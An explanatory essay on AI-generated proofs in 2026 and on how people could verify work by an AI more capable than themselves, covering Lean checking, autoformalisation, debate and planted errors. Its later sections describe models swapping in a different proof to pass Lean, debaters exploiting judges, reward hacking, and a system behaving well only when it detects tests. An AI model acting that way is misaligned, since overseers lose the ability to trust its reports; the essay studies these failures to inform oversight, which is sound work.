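The formal statement is the hardest part to check by machine. For instance, Lean defines 1/0 as 0 because it is convenient for every division to have an answer. In Lean it is therefore true that some number has a reciprocal of zero, which a mathematician would call false. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but somebody who knows the subject has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Lean also does not assess whether a theorem is interesting or explain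 why it is true.

### From unit distances to fluid flow

The first celebrated result of 2026 was a proof that people could read. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Some grids give a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof by an unreleased model, which showed that for some fixed ε > 0 the number can exceed n^(1+ε) for infinitely many n.

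Mathematicians produced a digested version of the argument. Melanie Wood, one of those who examined it, noticed "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Within months, other mathematicians had built on the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five such papers, including one that disproves a different conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. If people did most of that work, they understood the idea well enough to use it elsewhere.

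*Ten advances*, released in August, also presents ten new results by an early version of the model that became GPT-6 Astra. One builds on Ramsey's theorem, which implies that any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. With three possible relationships instead of two, it takes 17 people to guarantee three who are all related in the same way. The model proved that the number of people needed grows faster than any exponential function of the number of possible relationships. OpenAI estimates that the computing used to find all ten solutions would cost a customer about $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument.

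On 8 September OpenAI announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that such flows can stop being smooth. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, about 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and also wrote a version in Lean.

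The proof uses an outside force, which Clay's official description of the problem allows, but it leaves open whether a fluid could do the same without one. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, and that two others, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were using it with AI on related equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of their progress, which OpenAI denied.

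Clay stated on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be unhurried. Mathematicians broadly believe the proof, but it has taught them little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up without any outside force. They omitted a numerical data file that readers need to check a key step, so the stronger claim remained unverified in late November.

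### Hundreds of manuscripts and a disputed theorem

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. News reports put the number of manuscripts at 722, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In February it had attempted ten research problems without formal proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that one attempt it had thought likely to be correct was probably wrong. Experts needed time to check those ten short proofs, and checking hundreds would take far longer.

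Three more results followed on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a thin needle in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released the model's output for these two results but withheld the third proof, which ran to 1,147 pages.

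It concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei. Another of Clay's prizes is for proving that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part. Its models finished a proof in ordinary language on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). A committee of five physicists would decide when to release the proof.

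The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. They published the code but withheld the 1,147 pages of text, which they did "not claim to fully understand". They released the text later that month, after many complaints about the secrecy.

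Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a persistent critic of hype in physics, objects that OpenAI proved the wrong thing. His *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as a mass gap. Physicists build the theory as the limit of simpler versions, and a compactness argument shows only that some of these versions approach some limit. For example, part of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... approaches 0 and another part approaches 1, so showing that limits exist does not show that there is a single right one. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper accompanying the code acknowledges that it does not prove uniqueness.

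Edward Witten, who helped to write the official description, still called the proof a "very important milestone". This is compatible with Woit's objection, since a result can matter without meeting the prize's conditions. The dispute is about whether the theorem deserves its name, which Lean cannot settle, so nobody has to find a mistake in the million lines of code. Some mathematicians had expected this difficulty. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London passed on Hales's view that the Yang–Mills problem is too vague to formalise, and that people would know a solution when they saw one.

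The later release of the text did not change Woit's opinion. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he calls the manuscript "slop" and complains that OpenAI presented another claim, about the Standard Model of particle physics, in a way he considers fraudulent. He concedes that a Lean-verified proof of something new and important shows that a paper contains something worthwhile, but adds that physicists have no such guarantee when a machine proposes a theory.

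### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November Alpöge also announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns a function that begins as an infinite sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some easily described exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only when the real part of s is exactly 1/2. These zeros control how far the number of primes up to x, written π(x), can stray from a standard estimate called li(x). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

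|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million.

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He did not release his work with Claude, which had filled more than 250,000 pages.

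A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully. Volunteers copied that statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several kernels written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

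Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument. Even that guarantee depends on assumptions, because Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked all 175,187 files himself, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

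This is much better evidence than "Simon says", because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check with software that Anthropic did not write, whereas the other Martians could not repeat Simon's work. The proof could be wrong only if several independent programs shared a fault or experts misread a short statement they had studied for other reasons. Both are possible, but a referee who read 900 pages of ordinary mathematics would be more likely to miss something. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the computer is "way pickier than I am".

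The proof still fails Easwaran's standard if considering the steps means reading them. At ten seconds a line, a mathematician who worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read the code. The Riemann hypothesis may still have a readable proof. According to Understanding AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They have not finished checking it. If it is right, the hypothesis has a proof short enough to read.

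Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof. On 22 November, Clay still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

### When the paper and the code differ

Alpöge's release contained no written argument that could differ from the code. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release contained both a written argument and code, and the Lean check does not guarantee the written argument, though readers could easily assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, which is about autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

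They begin with a simple theorem. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

A model was asked to translate a flawed argument into a Lean proof that compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it. The argument was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but it factorised the polynomial incorrectly. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the incorrect factorisation gives −1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

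Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code. One step in the paper concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join up. The operator N takes the rate of change of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The proof needs to limit how rough N⁻¹F can be, given how smooth F is. Write ‖F‖ with the subscript m for the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m. The paper and the code then contain different bounds:

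Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m. Controlling m derivatives of the output takes four extra derivatives of F in the paper and five in the Lean code. The Lean bound is weaker because it assumes more about F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split F into waves of different frequencies k. Reversing N can multiply a wave by up to k, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by up to k^m. If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/k^(m+4), so each wave contributes at most about k · k^m / k^(m+4), or 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute at most about 1/k², and the sum of 1/k² over all k is finite. The Lean proof uses m + 5 derivatives, which gives 1/k³ instead, and that sum converges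 faster.

Another passage, about the pressure in the fluid, differs more seriously because the code contains both a different bound and a different argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They argue that the code does not show that the paper is correct, so the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. Anders Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

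The extra derivative does not undermine the theorem, since the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. But it could harm later work if a mathematician took the stronger bound from the paper, believing that Lean had checked it. No software has verified that bound, and perhaps no person has read it closely.

### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose that an author lists all polynomials p with whole-number coefficients in a certain number of variables, chooses one, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

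p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is basic algebra, but only if r exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, and the remark is about nothing.

A program can easily produce Lean code that hides the problem. For example, with the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the number the author defined does not exist. But by convention, Lean returns 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers. It therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1 and confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. The code compiles even though the original sentence refers to a number that does not exist.

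A faithful translator would have to work out whether r exists. Turing showed that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually halt. Later mathematicians showed how to turn questions about halting into questions about polynomials with no more than nine unknowns. Asking whether the equation has no solution for some n is therefore equivalent to asking whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. This is harder than the halting problem, because even a machine that could determine whether the program halts on any particular input might have to try infinitely many inputs. Bastounis and colleagues use more elaborate definitions to make the question harder still, without limit.

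The theorem applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none is possible. People cannot meet that standard either, unless human mathematicians can do what no program can. The theorem does not cover a translator that may also answer "I don't know", or one that asks the author to prove that r exists, as a good referee would. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program halts, even though no general method can determine whether every program does.

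The theorem also does not explain the mistakes that Bastounis and colleagues found, because the choice between four derivatives and five is not an undecidable problem. The models changed the argument because their only test of success was whether Lean accepted the proof, and a different proof of the same theorem passes that test. Developers could also test whether each step in the code matches a step in the paper. This check might be unreliable, but the theorem gives no reason to think it would usually fail on the kind of mathematics people write.

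The evidence from practice is mixed. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified definitions and results. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors, and one found no accurately formalised statements in a book that Meta claimed to have translated 56% of. But when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare OpenAI's paper with its code, it found the mismatch over derivatives in about three and a half minutes.

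People can handle the problem when a long proof leads to one short statement, as with the Riemann hypothesis. They had to examine only that statement and its definitions, and software could check the rest. A library of 45,000 translated results is harder to check because somebody may later rely on any of them, and a mistake in one can affect everything built on it.

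## How people could check a more capable investigator

Mathematicians could accept 17 million lines of Lean that none of them had read because they already had an exact statement of the theorem and software that could test every step. A biologist has neither when she considers a claim that a compound slows Alzheimer's disease. If the claim came from an AI system that knew more biochemistry than anyone alive, she could not judge the system's reasoning and would need another way to decide whether to believe the claim.

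### Relying on other people

Scientists already believe many things they cannot check, as the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His example was a physics article with 99 authors. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. They then split into five groups to examine more than two million photographs, in which they found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

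Hardwig argued that someone can be justified in believing a claim because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Her evidence is about the other person, who may be relying on others too, but eventually somebody must have evidence for the claim itself. She can check one expert by asking others, but she is still relying on experts. She can also refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. Hardwig noted that bias and bad faith matter more to outsiders than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments and will eventually expose a cheat. If an AI system were better at science than every human, all humans would be outsiders rather than its peers.

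A scientist's colleagues trust her partly because of her track record. She also has a reputation to lose, rivals who would gain by exposing her, and a university that could dismiss her for making up data.

People can judge AI systems by their track records, much as they judge scientists. They can test a system on more problems in a week than a scientist faces in a career, although the results may be less informative once the developer updates the model. The incentives that help keep scientists honest apply poorly to AI. As far as anyone knows, an AI system has no career to protect, and its behaviour depends on what its developers rewarded in training. The company that sells it has a reputation to protect, but it also profits from announcing discoveries.

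Rivals could still expose the system's mistakes if they could find them, but they may need other AI systems to do so. People would have to be accountable for the results. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that we cannot hold an algorithm accountable for what it tells us in the way we hold a human witness accountable. We can hold its developer or user accountable, but they may be no better able to check the result than anyone else.

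### Trusting a process because it is reliable

The main philosophical defence of relying on opaque computing is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) developed for simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They adapted it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. In Durán and Formanek's version, a scientist must show that a simulation is reliable to be justified in believing its result, but she does not have to be able to follow its steps.

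Someone checking a method's results can draw on four kinds of evidence. First, programmers can verify that the code solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and scientists can validate the results against measurements. Second, they can see whether quite different models agree. Third, they can look at the method's past successes and failures. Fourth, they can ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself.

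Durán and Formanek's example of agreement between models is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other treated the population of each area as a group. The epidemics peaked within days of each other, although the second model consistently predicted more infections. Both simulations started from the same conditions, so they could agree even if those conditions were wrong. Each kind of evidence must itself be reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of requirements ends.

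A more serious objection is that a system's past reliability may not extend to new problems. Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a case where the situations were less similar than they looked. Engineers reused navigation software from the Ariane 4 rocket in its successor, Ariane 5. The software stored horizontal velocity as a number that could not exceed 32,767. That limit was high enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and the number overflowed. About 37 seconds after its first launch in 1996, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

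It is hard to say in advance which past cases are similar enough to a new one for an AI system's record to apply. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* points out that any process belongs to endlessly many types, some much more reliable than others. Suppose an AI system makes a claim about a new enzyme. The system might be right 95% of the time overall, 90% of the time about proteins, and 40% of the time about proteins unlike any in its training data. Reliabilism can't be applied until someone chooses one of these types. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a similar problem for medicine, where whether a doctor or an AI system ranks higher can depend on the level of comparison. People want an advanced AI scientist mainly for problems unlike any already solved, where its record will be shortest.

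One reply is that reliability is more than a track record. *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes it as a propensity to give true results over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up. But to know that a propensity will persist in a new case, we need some idea of what produces it. Alvarado (2024) writes in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that a device's reliability depends on features inside it, and considers this a major challenge for the theory.

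Even a very high success rate may not be enough if the rare errors are terrible. Humphreys argues that one egregious mistake can be reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but once picks out an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors occur when some evidence of reliability was missing, incorrect or inadequate. For instance, a formal check of the Ariane code would have caught the overflow. This explanation works well after an accident but is less useful beforehand, when nobody knows what is missing. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* adds that when using a system needs a moral justification, the people who deploy it also need robust human processes around it.

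*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of asking it to explain itself. The ideal test would establish that a particular result is right, regardless of the system's past performance. Such tests exist for some problems in mathematics.

### Checking without following

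In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a machine claims that the answer is C. To check it, toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column r of zeros and ones, then see whether

A(Br) = Cr

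If C is the correct product of A and B, then A(Br) equals Cr for any column r. Computing Br first avoids multiplying A by B, so the check needs only three products of a matrix and a column, each of which takes a million multiplications.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine gives 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), multiplying r by B and then by A gives (22, 50), while multiplying r by the machine's answer gives (22, 51), so the check catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the check misses it. Of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s, two catch the error.

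A wrong answer of any size passes at most half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d · rⱼ + (terms that do not involve rⱼ)

Once all the other coins have been tossed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero. The wrong answer therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. With 20 separate random columns, the probability is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and the saving grows with the size of the matrices.

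Nobody has to know how the machine found C, whether it has been right before, or whether it is trying to deceive. The only condition is that it must commit to an answer before it receives the columns. Otherwise, it could design a wrong answer that would pass the check.

In the 1980s computer scientists asked how much more a weak checker could establish by questioning a powerful machine that might give false answers than it could alone. Such an exchange is called an interactive proof. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind man that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. If she is right every time, he can be convinced that the colours differ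 even though he can't see the difference.

Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a checker with modest computing power can use this approach to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The checker turns the claim into algebra and asks the investigator about it at random points. A liar has to support each false statement with a simpler false one, until the checker can test one directly.

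However, Shamir's method applies only to questions with an exact mathematical form, which excludes questions such as whether a compound slows Alzheimer's disease. The machine must also be able to work out the answers.

### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight is the search for ways a less capable judge can check the work of a more capable system. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

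Suppose the two systems disagree about the total of a billion numbers, which is too many for the judge to add up. The judge asks each for the subtotals of the first and second halves. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks that half and repeats the process, and after 30 rounds he reaches a single number he can look up. If one debater has been honest throughout, the judge will find the other one's mistake. Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge with modest computing power can settle the same class of problems as in Shamir's theorem. They hoped that debates in ordinary language would work similarly because it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

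In the example, the honest debater always knows which half contains the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem that can arise when the honest debater does not know this, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and the honest one can tell that the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. If the judge accepts every argument that a critic distrusts but cannot fault, he will accept the false conclusion, but rejecting them all would mean rejecting many good arguments too.

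*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The estimator does not have to find the exact flaw. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computing. An honest prover can always win too, but only if its argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion much.

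An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be right is unstable. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. Few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%. An argument from many overlapping pieces of evidence is more stable because it can still hold if a few of them turn out to be wrong. Some problems may have no stable argument that a prover could find efficiently, so judges could still reject a true claim.

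### How weaker judges do in practice

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the researchers could check every answer. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In a comparison condition, the judge received only the proposer's defence of its answer.

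The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. It raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs, where it was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judges in those pairs also checked the answer much less often once a critic had given its opinion. They treated that opinion as testimony, as Hardwig's layperson would, although they could have checked the answer themselves.

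Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. The method therefore takes less work, but the experiment provides little evidence about the theory of debate, which relies on narrowing a disagreement over many rounds. The judges could also work through the code or puzzle themselves, which a judge of a new theory in biology often could not do.

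Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead had a single AI adviser arguing for one answer.

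The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and if all of them had guessed, they would have got at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started well below 50%, so part of its rise may be a return towards the average. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a higher final score, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

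Debate had mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If weaker models cannot reliably benefit from debate, people cannot simply delegate the judging to them.

Debate may be more useful in training, when a system learns from the judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly than models given standard training by an AI judge. They also cite an experiment on mathematical reasoning in which debate training raised accuracy but debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared methods of oversight in four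 games, and every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger relative to its overseer.

### Predictions, replications and planted errors

People can test an investigator's empirical claims without understanding its reasoning if it has to predict what they will find. Debate cannot settle whether a compound slows a disease, because somebody has to run the experiment.

In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an undiscovered metal about 5.9 times as dense as water. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev, who had never seen the metal, suggested measuring it again, and a purer sample gave 5.9. Even a chemist who rejected the periodic table could have checked that prediction. Mendeleev also predicted elements that do not exist, including one lighter than hydrogen. People would therefore have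 to record all of an AI system's predictions before the experiments and count the wrong ones. They should also give the system more credit for correct predictions that were unlikely under existing theories.

A test of a prediction is only as reliable as its measurements, so scientists also want other laboratories to repeat important experiments. In 2015 a large collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 had found statistically significant results, but only about a third of the repeats did. Replication can reveal faulty equipment, luck and fraud, but it often costs as much as the original work. If an AI system produced 1,000 results, a laboratory might be able to repeat only 50 chosen at random. Even if all 50 held up, the system's error rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence, and nobody would know which of the other 950 results, if any,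 were wrong.

Planted errors test the people or systems doing the checking. In September 2010 a small team secretly added a fake gravitational wave to data from the LIGO detectors. The rest of the collaboration found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. The test showed that they could recognise a real signal.

Planting errors in an AI system's work can help people estimate how many real errors a reviewer has missed. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, they have found 80% of them. If they also found 40 real errors, and those are 80% of the total, the work originally contained about 50 real errors and about 10 remain. But the estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. People can plant only errors they can think of, and a more capable investigator may make mistakes that nobody has thought of.

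### Where the checks fail

Some effects take so long to appear that they are hard to check. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the daughters until 1971, when the daughters were teenagers and young women. Repeating the early trials would not have revealed this, because they followed the pregnancies and not the children's later lives. An AI system could predict an early warning sign that doctors could measure within a year, but they would still need a reason to think that the sign leads to the disease.

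Checks can also fail if the investigator produces the data. Around 2000, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs published results on tiny transistors that other laboratories could not reproduce. In 2002 physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise, and an inquiry found that he had fabricated data. They might have missed the fraud if he had varied the noise. An AI system that runs its own laboratory could also mislead people unintentionally, for example by miscalibrating an instrument and then using it to confirm its own predictions. Reanalysing its files would not reveal the fault, so someone else has to keep some of the samples and measure them with different equipment.

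AI judges can share the investigator's errors. If three judges each miss 10% of mistakes independently, all three will miss only one mistake in 1,000. If they have the same blind spot, they will all miss one in ten. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, when two language models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that when seven different AI judges discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, but seven copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion.

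*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) warns that systems trained on the same texts may converge on the same methods, and that false results can enter the literature and become training data for the next models. A newer AI judge might then accept an error because it had learned the error from an older system. Human judges also share blind spots, but these differ at least partly from the machines', which is a reason to keep some people involved even when they are less accurate.

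A system may also learn to pass the check instead of getting the right answer. Urania's early detector designs, for example, worked well only at the frequencies that its developers had tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced a diesel car's pollution only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI system that could recognise planted errors or test questions might likewise work carefully only when it detected them.

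Freivalds's test works even against an opponent who knows how it operates, because only the coin tosses have to stay secret. People who check empirical research could copy this by choosing at random which results to replicate after a system has committed to them. They would also have to make their tests look like ordinary work, which becomes harder as the system gets better at telling the two apart.

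## Peer review, authorship and publication when machines produce the results

Scientists rarely plant errors in each other's work or repeat each other's experiments. They leave most checking to journals and conferences, which send papers to other researchers for review, name the people responsible for them, and publish them where critics can find them. These arrangements developed when writing a paper took much longer than reading one.

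### What each arrangement contributes

Peer review catches fewer errors than its reputation suggests. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of the medical papers they sent to 607 reviewers for the BMJ. On average, reviewers found about three errors per paper. Reviewers also disagree about quality. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on 23% of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

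Authorship gives critics somebody to question. An author can supply missing data, explain a strange step or withdraw the paper.

Publication exposes a result to people the editors would not have thought to ask. Specialists challenged the A-Lab's claim to have made new materials after its paper had passed peer review. Publication also creates a fixed record, so later readers can tell what someone claimed and when. Companies often announce AI results before they provide such a record. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024 but whose methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

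### More papers than reviewers

The AI conference NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. AAAI, another large one, received almost 29,000 for its January 2026 meeting, more than twice as many as the year before. The field was growing anyway, so AI writing tools account for only part of this. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in 2025 that scientists who seemed to use language models posted about a third more papers on the preprint server arXiv than similar scientists who didn't. On two other preprint servers, one for biology and one for social science, the difference was over 50%.

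Belinda Mo's position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is about the gap between producing and verifying research. The gap grows because conferences recruit reviewers mainly from the people who submit papers. Suppose 1,000 researchers write 1,000 papers a year, each paper needs three reviews, and each review takes a day. Each researcher then owes three days of reviewing a year. If AI triples the number of papers but doesn't speed up careful reading, each researcher owes nine days.

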